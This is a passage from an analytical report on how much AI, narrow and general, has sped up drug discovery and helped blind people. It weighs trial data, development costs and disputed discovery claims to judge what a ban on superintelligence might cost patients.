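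The version of AlphaFold that Google DeepMind released in 2021 leaves out much of what a chemist wants to know. It shows a protein in a fixed shape, but proteins move, and some drugs attach to pockets that open only briefly. It doesn't show where a drug would sit in the protein or how tightly it would bind. It also predicts the effects of single mutations poorly, and it can't predict whether blocking the protein would make a patient better.

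Later models have filled some of these gaps. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts how a protein fits together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. Boltz-2, which researchers at MIT and the company Recursion released in 2025, estimates how tightly a molecule will bind. Its developers say it comes close to the accuracy of physics simulations and runs about a thousand times faster. Other models design new proteins. Predicting how proteins move is still a weakness. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* presents rentosertib as a success for structure prediction on a favourable kind of target, one that mostly keeps a single shape.

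AlphaFold has already been useful in medical research. At Oxford, Matthew Higgins and his team couldn't get a sharp enough picture of a protein that the malaria parasite needs in order to develop inside mosquitoes. They combined AlphaFold's prediction with their own measurements to work out the protein's shape, which helped them decide which parts to use in a vaccine. In 2023 Insilico reported using an AlphaFold prediction for CDK20, a protein linked to liver cancer. No laboratory had measured the shape of CDK20. Within 30 days, and after making only seven molecules, Insilico's chemists had one that attached to it, though weakly. A second round produced one that attached more strongly. That is impressively quick, but it is only the start of making a drug. New drugs often take ten years or more to develop, so few could yet owe much to AlphaFold.

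### Finding and improving the molecule

For rentosertib, Insilico used a second program, Chemistry42, to generate molecules. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* explains that the program looked for molecules that would bond with one part of TNIK, and that the design included an oily section to fill a deep pocket nearby. Chemists then made and tested candidates. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that the chosen molecule reduced scarring in several organs in animals, whether swallowed, inhaled or applied to the skin.

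The company went from looking for a target to choosing a drug candidate in about 18 months. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* gives the usual time as three to five years. Another review, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development*, repeats an estimated cost of $150,000 but warns that the industry reported these figures itself. The time saved is probably real, but the cost can't include much of the work of building the software.

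Researchers looking for antibiotics have used even simpler AI. In 2020 Jonathan Stokes, James Collins and colleagues at MIT tested about 2,300 molecules to see which ones stopped the bacterium *E. coli* from growing. They trained a neural network on the results to learn which arrangements of atoms tended to work. They used it to score about 6,000 compounds that other researchers had developed for various purposes, and looked for high scorers that didn't resemble known antibiotics. One was a failed diabetes drug, which they named halicin. It killed several drug-resistant bacteria and cured infected mice.

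In 2023 the group and its collaborators announced abaucin, which they had found with a similar method. It attacks *Acinetobacter baumannii*, a bacterium that causes dangerous hospital infections, and leaves most other bacteria alone. In 2025 Collins's laboratory reported using generative AI to design antibiotics from scratch. Chemists made 24 of the designs, and seven killed bacteria selectively. The two best worked in mice, one against drug-resistant gonorrhoea and the other against MRSA.

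Small specialised networks work here because a laboratory can cheaply test whether thousands of molecules kill bacteria. The networks need no knowledge of medicine. But killing bacteria is only part of what an antibiotic has to do, and neither halicin nor abaucin appears to have reached human trials.

Some specialised models also predict safety. They learn from past tests which molecules damage the liver or disturb the heart's rhythm, so chemists can drop an unsafe design before making it. They don't replace tests in cells and animals, and neither the models nor those tests catch every problem. Liver problems were among the main side effects when patients took rentosertib.

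### The rentosertib trial

After a first trial in 78 healthy volunteers, Insilico tested rentosertib in 71 people with IPF in China. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports that the investigators randomly assigned 17 patients to a placebo and 18 to each of three doses for 12 weeks. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking what, and patients could stay on their usual medicines. The trial mainly tested safety, but the investigators also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a deep breath.

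Patients on the highest dose, 60 mg once a day, gained an average of 98.4 ml, while those on the placebo lost 20.3 ml. A change of about 80 ml is enough to matter to patients, according to *TechBio 3.0*, so the gain would be valuable if it is real.

The groups were too small to be sure of that. The plausible range for the highest dose was a gain of 10.9 to 185.9 ml, and for the placebo it was from a loss of 116.1 ml to a gain of 75.6 ml. A rough calculation from those ranges puts the difference between the groups at about 119 ml, with a plausible range from slightly below zero to about 250 ml. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* says that patients gained 98.4 ml "versus placebo", but that figure is the change in the treated group alone. Small trials in IPF can produce similar results without AI. Pulmonary Fibrosis News' *Oral therapy GRI-0621 boosts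 lung function, repairs tissue in IPF* reports a 99 ml advantage over placebo in a 12-week, 35-patient trial of GRI-0621, an oral form of an old skin medicine.

Safety is also uncertain. Peking Union Medical College Hospital's *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* says the trial found no serious safety issues, and *TechBio 3.0* says the drug caused no serious adverse events at the highest dose. But by AJMC's count, seven of the 18 patients on that dose had a serious adverse event, compared with three of the 17 on the placebo. People with IPF are often very ill, so the disease may explain most of these events, but the trial had too few patients to tell.

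In September 2026 doctors gave rentosertib to the first patient in a phase 3 trial, the large final test before a company asks for approval. Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) says the trial will enrol 320 patients and last 52 weeks. Xu expects approval to take three or four years if everything goes well.

### Better molecules, but not yet better targets

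A 2024 analysis by Madura Jayatunga and colleagues, cited by AJMC, found that 80% to 90% of AI-discovered molecules had passed phase 1 trials, which mainly test safety. That is well above the usual rate. About 40% had passed phase 2, which tests whether a drug works. That is about the usual rate, though the figure came from only about ten drugs. The pattern makes sense if AI has become good at designing molecules with the right chemical properties but not much better at identifying which target matters in a disease.

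Later results fit the pattern. In December 2025 the drug company Takeda announced that zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, had succeeded in two phase 3 trials. Its discoverers used computer simulation and machine learning to design a very precise molecule, but they already knew from human genetics and a competitor's drug that the target was a good one. Earlier that year Recursion dropped REC-994, a drug for a disease of blood vessels in the brain. The company had chosen it with AI that compares images of cells, but early hints of benefit disappeared with longer follow-up. Rentosertib is a harder test of AI than zasocitinib because AI also chose its target.

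A general research system might be more useful for choosing a drug target. The choice requires weighing thousands of papers from different fields, many of them wrong, and there is no clean set of right answers from which a specialised model could learn.

### Google's Co-Scientist

In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) describe a system that Google built from several copies of its general model Gemini. Each copy acts as an agent with its own instructions. After a scientist types in a research goal, one agent searches the literature and drafts hypotheses, and another criticises them as a journal's reviewer would. A third runs a tournament between pairs of hypotheses, and a hypothesis's rating rises when it wins, like a chess player's. Another agent combines and rewrites the best hypotheses, and the cycle repeats.

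Co-Scientist's ratings of its own answers kept rising the longer it ran. Human experts also ranked its answers against those of three ordinary models on 11 research problems, where 1 was best and 4 was worst. Co-Scientist came first, but its average rank of 2.36 was only slightly better than the 2.5 expected from a random order.

The laboratory tests provide better evidence. In one, Google's researchers looked for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. They gave Co-Scientist a list of 2,300 approved drugs, and oncologists picked five of its 30 best suggestions to test. Three of the five killed leukaemia cells in a dish. One of those, binimetinib, had already given disappointing results in a trial with heavily treated leukaemia patients. Co-Scientist proposed giving it to newly diagnosed patients instead.

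The researchers then asked Co-Scientist for drugs that nobody had any laboratory evidence for. Experts chose three, and one of them, KIRA6, worked. It halved the growth of one type of leukaemia cell at a concentration of 10 nanomolar, compared with 180 for non-leukaemia cells. But two other types of leukaemia cell needed 870 and 1,750, so KIRA6 would harm the non-leukaemia cells at doses too low to work on those two types. Co-Scientist also proposed seven drug combinations, but the drugs consistently reinforced each other in only two of them across both kinds of leukaemia cell that the researchers tried.

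Gottweis and colleagues report two more tests. In the first, experts chose three of Co-Scientist's proposed targets for liver scarring, and drugs against two of them reduced scarring in small clumps of human liver tissue. The second asked how certain pieces of DNA that carry antibiotic resistance spread between species of bacteria. A team at Imperial College London had found the answer but not yet published it. The DNA uses the tails of different viruses to get into new hosts, and within two days Co-Scientist ranked that explanation first. *New Scientist* later reported that the researchers had given it their 2023 paper, which already described this DNA as stealing viruses' tails. Co-Scientist therefore started with much of the answer, though the step it added was still useful.

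People set the goals, supplied the list of drugs, chose what to test and did all the laboratory work. Gottweis and colleagues call the results preliminary and note that the system can't read papers behind paywalls or find the many failed experiments that nobody publishes.

### Robin and a candidate for an eye disease

FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, tried to automate more of the process. Its system, Robin, searches the literature, suggests experiments, analyses the results and uses them to suggest more. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested the system on dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness with few treatments.

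Robin reviewed 151 papers and listed ten ways the disease might do its damage. The one it ranked highest involved a layer of cells behind the retina that clears away waste by swallowing it. These cells do this badly in people with the disease, so Robin proposed finding a drug that makes them swallow more. It reviewed about 400 more papers and suggested 30 existing drugs. The scientists tested the top five, and one of them, a laboratory compound called Y-27632, worked. Robin then suggested a second round of drugs. The scientists tested ten, and the best was ripasudil, which Japanese doctors already use for glaucoma.

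Robin's analysis found that ripasudil made the cells swallow 7.5 times as much as untreated cells did. When people analysed the same data, they found an increase of only 1.75 times. Analysing this kind of experiment means deciding which readings are healthy single cells and which are debris, and those choices can change the result. The human figure is still an improvement, but the gap is a good reason not to leave the analysis to AI.

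According to Ghareeb and colleagues, nobody had suggested using ripasudil for this disease before. But researchers had proposed the same class of drugs for the wet form of macular degeneration, and one of the papers Robin read had shown that Y-27632, another drug in that class, helped the same eye cells. Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge this and describe Robin's strength as combining existing insights from the literature. People ran every experiment and wrote the detailed instructions for Robin's data analysis. They also replaced the material Robin had proposed for the cells to swallow with plastic beads, which were easier to get. The evidence is still from cells in a dish, so ripasudil may not improve patients' sight.

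Connecting known facts to treatments sooner could help a lot of people. Ghareeb and colleagues list cases in which scientists had the important facts years before anyone turned them into a treatment. They put the delay at 22 years for ketamine and 13 for KarXT, a schizophrenia drug. If the literature holds many more such cases, a system like Robin could find some of them without any improvement in the underlying model.

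### Anthropic's enzyme and the Copenhagen group

In September 2026, Anthropic said its new biology laboratory had used Claude, the company's general model, to find a previously unknown system of enzymes "with only high-level direction from our scientists" (*Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, 2026). Amodei told the UN Security Council that the system might be a new way to edit genes.

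Anthropic's biologists asked Claude to search a huge database of DNA for new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 agents worked for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for this type of enzyme and picked 20 for a closer look. One agent noticed short, repeating pieces of DNA beside one of the genes, in viruses that infect bacteria. The gene-editing technique CRISPR came from similar repeats in bacteria. Human scientists then ran experiments, which Anthropic says suggest the enzyme system may be programmable, like CRISPR.

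Nobody knows what the system does, and other scientists have yet to review the results. Anthropic told reporters that earlier studies had identified the enzyme itself. It claims that only the repeating DNA and a second protein of unknown function are new, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*.

Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been working on the same system for four years. The New York Times reported his account in a story republished by The Irish Times as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Mestre says he first saw the enzymes in 2022 and his group identified the accompanying RNA molecules more than a year ago, according to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог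 Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, a Russian summary of the Times' story. He says his group used the same 2022 experimental data that Anthropic says Claude found by itself. He had also uploaded drafts of his unpublished work to his private Claude account.

Mestre doesn't accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work. He told CNN that information about it might have entered the model's training, but he thinks it more likely that Anthropic's staff gave the search more knowledge and direction than the announcement suggests, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing the system, that it hadn't trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists can't see those conversations. Outsiders can't check this without access to the company's records.

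Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin who is not involved in the dispute, points out that four of the six people behind Anthropic's paper are senior molecular biologists. One of them used to work for Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR. Finkelstein thinks AI is very good at "grunt work when orchestrated by experts in the field". Gustavo Sudre of King's College London is more struck by how broad the AI's instructions were. He thinks it is a real change for an AI to decide for itself what is interesting in the data.

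Both could be right. The agents probably chose what to look at, and experts knew which enzymes were worth searching for and could recognise a good answer. Neither account requires AI that outperforms all humans. In Mestre's, a university group had already found the system with some help from Claude as an ordinary chatbot, and in Anthropic's, an existing general model found it independently.

The discovery is also at a very early stage. Anthropic's agents noticed the repeats quickly, but finding out what they are for may take much longer, as it did with CRISPR. Amodei's forecast of a compressed century depends on AI speeding up that work too.

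Specialised AI can also find and design useful enzymes. Doudna's colleagues at the Innovative Genomics Institute have used machine-learning tools to search for relatives of known CRISPR enzymes. Her team has since used an AI design platform to create a new enzyme that cuts DNA, according to Fierce Biotech's *Nobel Laureate Jennifer Doudna enters AI protein design arena*. In those projects, people decided what to look for and used the software to find or make it.

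### General systems that use specialised models

Many research teams now combine specialised and general models. The review *From Generative Molecular Design to Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* describes a typical arrangement, in which a language model plans the work and calls on other programs to do parts of it. To check whether a molecule could block a protein, for example, the language model sends the protein's sequence and the molecule's formula to a program such as AlphaFold 3, gets back a predicted structure with confidence scores, and uses these to decide what to try next. The language model has learned when to use the specialised program and how to act on its results, but hasn't become any better at predicting structures itself.

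The Virtual Lab, from James Zou's group at Stanford, is a team of AI agents that play scientists with different specialities. In 2024 the group asked them to adapt nanobodies, which are small antibodies, to new variants of the Covid virus. The agents chose AlphaFold and two other specialised programs, and produced 92 designs. Most could be made in the laboratory, and two attached better to recent variants while still recognising the original virus. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) lists the Virtual Lab among systems with laboratory-tested results, alongside Co-Scientist and Robin.

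Other systems haven't gone as far. *OpenScientist* describes a system that runs Claude Sonnet 4.5, a general model from 2025, with add-ons for particular biological databases and analyses. In *A Framework for Autonomous AI-Driven Drug Discovery*, a language model searched specialised data for new cancer targets and suggested three in under ten minutes. But proposing a target is easy, and we can't know whether those three are any good without experiments.

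Because of this division of work, if a law held general models at today's level, scientists could still improve the whole system by connecting those models to better versions of AlphaFold as these appeared, though it would improve less than it otherwise might. Gottweis and colleagues designed Co-Scientist so that its operators can replace Gemini with a newer model, and they expect better hypotheses each time. Their own 2025 comparison gives some support for this, since newer reasoning models did nearly as well as Co-Scientist with far less computing.

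But a combined system has the breadth and autonomy that worry campaigners, even if it is far from superhuman and a laboratory uses it only to look for drugs.

### Which discoveries needed a general system

People produced the antibiotics, rentosertib and AlphaFold's predictions by asking narrow questions that specialised models helped to answer, without needing a general system.

Co-Scientist and Robin needed breadth to read widely, form hypotheses and plan tests, but it is less clear that their discoveries required it. In early 2020 the British company BenevolentAI looked for existing drugs that might help with Covid-19, using a database of links between genes, diseases and drugs that software had partly extracted from scientific papers. The search pointed to baricitinib, an arthritis pill. A large British trial later found that it cut deaths among hospital patients by about 13%, and American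 regulators approved it for Covid in 2022. A specialised system, guided by people, therefore found a new use for an existing drug that went on to save lives, which neither Co-Scientist nor Robin has yet done.

The advantage of general systems seems to be that they need less preparation. BenevolentAI spent years building its database, whereas a scientist can type a disease into Robin and soon have a list of candidate drugs. For rare diseases that no company has built software for, this could mean that someone looks for a treatment when otherwise nobody would.

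None of these discoveries needed AI beyond human level across the board, but that is limited evidence about what a ban would cost, because no such AI existed. It matters more that existing systems don't seem to be running out of things to find. Most of them are new, and their best suggestions still need to be tested in animals or people.

The strongest medical argument for AI smarter than today's is the failure rate of drugs in phase 2 trials. Current AI hasn't clearly improved that rate, possibly because scientists don't understand diseases such as Alzheimer's well enough to choose the right target. Robin's method of connecting published facts won't help if the crucial fact hasn't been published. A far more capable system might work out which experiment would reveal it. But if the existing evidence fits several explanations equally well, the system would still have to wait for the experiment's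 results.

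## What slows new treatments besides a shortage of intelligence

Even if a much smarter AI picked the right target for every disease tomorrow, scientists would still have to make a drug for each target and test it in people. How much patients would lose under a ban on superintelligence therefore depends partly on how much of the time it takes to develop a cure is spent thinking.

### From the laboratory to the patient

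A drug that does well in cells and animals goes through three phases of trials in people, and the company then sends the results to a regulator such as the FDA.

*Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) estimates the time and cost of each stage from data for 2000 to 2018. *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024) calculates success rates from nearly 11,000 drug programmes between 2014 and 2023. The table takes times, costs and the success rate for laboratory tests from the first paper, and the other success rates from the second. The months run from the start of one stage to the start of the next, and the costs are direct spending on one drug.

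| Stage | Months | People per trial | Direct cost | Share that goes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal tests | 31 | None | $12 million | 68% |
| Phase 1 | 17 | 51 | $7 million | 47% |
| Phase 2 | 27 | 235 | $21 million | 28% |
| Phase 3 | 26 | 630 | $89 million | 55% |
| FDA review | 16 | None | $3 million | 92% |

The stages add up to nearly ten years, and the laboratory figure probably leaves out much of the search for a target. Development may also have become slower. IQVIA's *Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval* (2026) gives a median of 10 years in 2025 for clinical development alone. Sertkaya and colleagues allow for overlapping trials, whereas IQVIA, which runs trials for drug companies, finds that companies often leave gaps between them. According to IQVIA's *Global Trends in R&D 2025* (2025), these gaps added about 17 months to a typical programme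 in 2024. The IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that they grew by another three months in 2025.

Sertkaya and colleagues estimate that direct spending on one approved drug averages $173 million. Adding the cost of drugs that failed brings the total to $516 million, and adding what investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited brings it to $879 million, so failure and waiting make up about 80% of the cost. Other estimates vary widely. Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development*, found a median of $708 million and a mean of $1.31 billion. Deloitte's *Navigating the GLP-1 boom*, which covers only the 20 drug companies that spend the most on research, puts the average at $2.67 billion in 2025.

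### Why most drugs fail

By Chancellor's figures, only 6.7% of programmes that enter phase 1 end in an approved drug. He counts each pairing of a drug with a disease separately, so a medicine that treats one cancer and fails against four others counts as one success and four failures. Sertkaya and colleagues' older rates imply about 12.5%. On either count, phase 2 is the hardest stage to pass.

In *Need for NAMs*, Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026) collected published failure rates going back to 1963. About 91% of drugs that entered trials in the 2010s failed, roughly the same as in the 1960s. About 77% of the failures had biological causes, mostly that the drug didn't work well enough or wasn't safe. Companies dropped the rest for commercial or other reasons. Several of the researchers work for groups that promote alternatives to animal testing, and they use these figures to argue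 that animal tests predict human results poorly. That is a reasonable reading, but the figures alone can't show how many failures better laboratory tests would prevent.

A drug can work as designed and still fail because the protein it blocks turns out to matter little in the disease. Alzheimer's disease is the worst case. *Integration of biological avatars and digital twins for "ex vivo clinical trials"* reports that, of 230 Alzheimer's compounds that companies tested in trials between 2002 and 2012 and were no longer developing at the time of the count, one won approval.

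Human genetics is one of the best ways to avoid a bad drug target. Some people are born with a faulty copy of the PCSK9 gene, and they have low cholesterol and few heart attacks. This gave companies good reason to expect that blocking the protein would protect other people, and drugs that do so now lower cholesterol and prevent heart attacks. Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, estimate that drug mechanisms with this kind of genetic support are 2.6 times as likely to succeed as those without it. But such studies mostly cover drugs that companies had already tested, and *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* warns that the advantage may be different for future programmes.

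### A worked example

Suppose a drug takes 12 years to reach patients, with four years in the laboratory and eight in trials and review. Four years is in the middle of the usual range for finding a drug candidate, and eight is between the seven that Sertkaya and colleagues' figures imply and IQVIA's ten. Assume also that trials take just as long whether a person or an AI discovered the drug.

If AI made the laboratory work ten times faster, it would take about five months instead of four years. Patients would get the drug after 8.4 years instead of 12, a saving of 3.6 years. Making the work a thousand times faster would save less than five more months. The 3.6-year estimate is generous, because laboratory work includes growing cells and watching animals for side effects, which may be hard to speed up. If AI could speed up only half of the work tenfold, the saving would be 1.8 years.

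The next calculation keeps the speed the same but assumes a better choice of drugs. At Chancellor's rates, 100 programmes that enter phase 1 produce about 6.7 approvals (0.473 × 0.28 × 0.55 × 0.918 ≈ 0.067). The results below change only the phase 2 success rate.

| Change | Years to approval | Approvals per 100 programmes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 6.7 |
| Laboratory work ten times faster | 8.4 | 6.7 |
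| Phase 2 success rises from 28% to 40% | 12 | 9.6 |
| Phase 2 success doubles to 56% | 12 | 13.4 |
| No drug fails in phase 2 | 12 | 23.9 |

Faster laboratory work brings new drugs forward by 3.6 years, but after that one-time gain they arrive at the same rate as before unless companies also test more of them. Doubling the phase 2 success rate would double the number of new drugs each year for as long as the improvement lasted.

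Companies could use the extra speed to put ten times as many drugs into trials. At the same success rates, they would get ten times as many approvals, but they would also need ten times as many patients and ten times as much money. Choosing better drugs to test would lower the cost of each approval. Based on the direct costs above, trials and review cost roughly $430 million per approved drug at today's success rates, and would cost about $310 million if phase 2 success doubled.

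### How AI-discovered drugs have done so far

The 40% in the table is the phase 2 success rate from Jayatunga's 2024 analysis of AI-discovered molecules. ProMarket describes that rate as ordinary for the industry. But BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports that analysts at the data company PitchBook compare it with a current average of 29%, which makes AI look considerably better. Ten or so trials are too few to show whether AI-discovered drugs succeed more often than others. If their true success rate were 28%, at least four successes in ten trials would happen by luck about 30% of the time.

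A newer analysis, *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026), has a better comparison group. It compares AI-enabled drugs at small companies with other drugs at companies of the same size. The AI-enabled drugs had a phase 1 success rate of 75% over the latest three years, much higher than their peers' rate, and did about as well as their peers in phase 2. Too few had reached phase 3 to judge. Roland, a research director at IQVIA, warns that the group is small, and success rates across the whole industry have not improved.

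Success in phase 1 also depends on companies' decisions. Chancellor found that the phase 1 success rate for all drugs fell from over 75% in 2006–08 to below 40% in 2021–23, partly because companies now look for early signs of benefit and drop weak drugs sooner. A small company with one promising molecule has a strong reason to carry on, so its drugs may pass phase 1 more often without being better. Roland replies that weak drugs would then have failed more often in phase 2, and they didn't, which is some reassurance. If the advantage in phase 1 is real and the other rates stay at Chancellor's averages, 100 programmes would produce about 10.6 approvals instead of 6.7.

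For most of the AI-enabled drugs that Roland describes, developers used AI to design a molecule against a target that scientists already knew. Fewer used it to find the target, which is the use most likely to improve phase 2 results. AI-designed molecules can also be unsafe. Schrödinger, a company that designs drugs with physics simulations and machine learning, halted one called SGR-2921 in 2025 after two treatment-related deaths, according to IntuitionLabs. *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (IntuitionLabs, 2026) reports that the FDA had not fully approved any AI-discovered drug by October 2026.

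According to *Weight loss drugs boom drives pharma R&D returns*, Deloitte says AI has not yet made drug development cheaper or faster across the industry and is probably one reason the cost of each drug is rising. Deloitte recommends using AI throughout a company instead of in isolated projects, though as a consulting firm it has a commercial interest in that advice.

### Whether smarter AI would shorten trials

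The worked example assumes that trials stay the same length. Amodei disputes this in *Machines of Loving Grace*, arguing that trials are slow largely because most drugs work only slightly, so doctors need very large studies to tell whether they work. The statistics support him, because a trial that needs 800 patients to detect a drug's effect would need only about 200 if the effect were twice as large. An AI that understood a disease well enough to choose a much better target could therefore make trials smaller and more likely to succeed.

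AI might also find quicker ways to measure whether a drug works. Doctors testing HIV drugs don't have to wait for patients to develop AIDS, because the amount of virus in the blood shows within weeks whether a drug is working. A similar early sign for Alzheimer's disease would save years. But a plausible measure can mislead. Pfizer's drug torcetrapib raised "good" cholesterol by about 70%, but in 2006 the company stopped its main trial because more patients had died on the drug than in the comparison group. A smarter system might have foreseen this, but someone still has to show at least once that a new measure predicts what happens to patients, and that usually takes a long trial.

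A third idea is to simulate patients. A digital twin, which is a computer model of a particular person, could predict how each patient in a trial would have fared without the drug, so fewer people would need to take a placebo. Other researchers want to test drugs on tissue grown from patients' own cells before giving them to anyone. *Integration of biological avatars and digital twins* suggests that such tests could greatly reduce failures, but no trial has yet shown this.

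Simulation works best where data is already plentiful. Hospitals have records of thousands of people with lung disease who received the usual treatment, so a model can learn how such patients normally do. But no such records exist for a drug with a new mechanism, and a model of Alzheimer's disease can't represent a cause that scientists haven't found.

### Patients, factories and regulators

Trials take time partly because diseases progress slowly. The phase 3 trial of rentosertib will treat people for 52 weeks because the lungs scar slowly. A trial of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's disease has to follow healthy people until some of them would have become ill without the drug. Side effects can also take years to appear.

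Finding patients slows clinical trials. The median time to enrol them rose from 14.9 months in 2024 to 16.3 months in 2025, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), by an executive at IQVIA. IQVIA's *Therapeutic areas driving clinical trial growth* (2026) attributes much of the delay to cancer trials. Companies already use AI to search medical records for people who qualify. But some diseases have only a few hundred patients, and if AI produced many more candidate drugs, their trials would compete for the same people.

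Covid vaccines show how far money and coordination can shorten this waiting. In January 2020, Moderna's scientists designed their vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome, and American regulators authorised it that December. Testing and manufacturing took nearly all the time in between. Even that was unusually fast, because companies overlapped their trials, governments paid factories to start before the results came in, and infections were so common that the trials produced results quickly. Amodei's supporters could fairly reply that the vaccine depended on decades of earlier research, which smarter scientists might have finished sooner.

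Manufacturing can delay an effective treatment. Cell and gene therapies need complicated procedures, specialised equipment and strict quality checks, which can make them much more expensive to produce than ordinary drugs, according to *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*.

Approval in one country also doesn't bring a drug to patients in another. According to the IQVIA Institute's *Global Trends in R&D 2024* (2024), 113 (42%) of the drugs launched in the United States over five years were not available in the largest European countries. Patients there were waiting for a company to apply for approval or for a health service to pay for the drug.

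Regulators have already sped up and could go faster. The FDA based 59% of its new drug approvals on three or more trials in 2016, but 69% on a single trial in 2024, according to *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*. The review takes about 16 months, so even abolishing it would save less time than the tenfold speed-up in the laboratory, and would let through the 8% of drugs that fail at that stage.

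### What superintelligence could add

Specialised tools could save up to 3.6 years in the laboratory in the worked example, and closing the gaps between trials could save another year or more. Drug companies and regulators could do most of this with AI no smarter than today's. Genetic evidence should also help companies choose better drug targets, and developers can build narrow models to interpret it.

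Superintelligence would matter most for diseases that scientists don't understand. If it could predict perfectly which drugs would work, all 100 programmes would succeed instead of 6.7, a fifteenfold improvement that faster laboratory work could not achieve. This is a theoretical limit, and companies would still abandon some good drugs for commercial reasons. But if even 20 of the 100 programmes succeeded, the number of new drugs would triple.

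Sceptics can point out that better science has not made drug research more productive in the past. The number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending has fallen about 80-fold over six decades, according to *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*. Scientists gained genome sequencing, powerful computers and detailed pictures of proteins during that time. The decline doesn't prove that intelligence is useless, though. Chancellor suggests that researchers solved the easier problems first, and that new drugs now have to be better than good existing ones. Regulators also began to demand far more evidence in the 1960s.

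The disagreement depends largely on whether scientists already have the information they need. If they do, a system that could read and connect all of it might find the right targets soon. Scientists already had the information they needed about ketamine, one of the delayed treatments that Robin's developers list. If crucial facts about the human body are still unknown, someone has to measure them first. Genetics supports that view, since researchers learned which targets had genetic support by studying the DNA of very large numbers of people. Amodei would answer that clever people invented DNA sequencing, and that a smarter system could invent the next instrument. It might, but building the instrument and using it on enough patients would still take years.

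Superintelligence could save a few years on drugs that people would have found anyway, or it could produce several times as many cures. Nobody can yet say which is closer to the truth, and it probably varies between diseases. The first useful evidence should come from drugs whose targets AI chose, once enough of them have finished phase 2. If they succeed much more often than 28% of the time, scientists were missing something in the data they already had. But narrow AI will have found it, so that result would also weaken the claim that patients must wait for superintelligence.

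## Tools for disabled people and the general models behind them

An app for blind people can reach users without the trials and manufacturing that delay a drug, so disabled people would probably be the first to notice if a ban held back useful AI. Assistive technology is also the hardest case for a rule that permits only narrow AI, because the most flexible help now comes from general-purpose models.

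### Describing the world to blind people

Before 2023, most AI apps for blind people performed a few separate functions. Microsoft's Seeing AI had one mode for short pieces of text, another for whole documents, and others for barcodes, colours and scenes. For *Misfitting With AI* (2024), Alharbi, Lor and colleagues interviewed 26 blind people about such apps in the autumn of 2023. Three of them described needs just outside what the apps' designers had planned for. One had tried to follow the recipe on a brownie box, but the app mixed its lines with the nutrition information. Another found that the app read out the questions on a form without mentioning the blank spaces for the answers. A third spent about six minutes finding the barcode on a drink from a Mexican shop, and then the app didn't recognise the product.

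The company Be My Eyes had been connecting blind people with sighted volunteers by video since 2015. In March 2023 it announced an assistant that ran on GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest general-purpose model (*Introducing Be My AI (formerly Virtual Volunteer) for People who are Blind*, 2023). The user takes a photo, hears a description and can then ask about it, for example whether the milk is out of date. Other apps didn't allow such questions, according to AccessibleEU's *Be My AI*.

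Users became able to ask questions about a photo because GPT-4 had learned from pictures and text together, so it could discuss a photo much as it could a paragraph. Its developers didn't have to decide in advance what the photo would show. Be My Eyes also had to add little. *Guiding Multimodal Large Language Models with Blind and Low Vision People* (2025) adapts the company's instructions to the model for an experiment, and its version is just over a dozen short lines. They tell the model that it is helping a blind person, must transcribe text word for word on request, and may ask for another picture. Nearly all the ability comes from the general model, so a law that forbade such models would leave the company with little AI to use instead.

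OpenAI's *Be My Eyes* claims that the assistant can provide "the same level of context and understanding as a human volunteer". Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested a claim close to this one in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*. They built a similar app on GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, and 20 blind and low-vision people used it for two weeks in late 2024. They then compared 551 photos with what the app had told users.

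The app's first description of a photo contained no invented details in 91.8% of cases. In the group's earlier study of an app without a general model, only 32% of descriptions matched what a person would have said. Comparing these figures overstates the improvement, because the studies scored accuracy differently and a description that left out something important could still get full marks in the newer one. The researchers had also told GPT-4o to keep its first description to one sentence, which gave it fewer chances to make a mistake.

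The app did much worse when people asked questions, which they did for about two-thirds of the photos. It gave wrong answers to 22.2% of requests and declined to answer another 10.8%. When a question concerned text or graphics, 34.6% of the answers contained an error. Some of the errors were small but dangerous, such as giving a dose as 200 mg instead of 100 mg.

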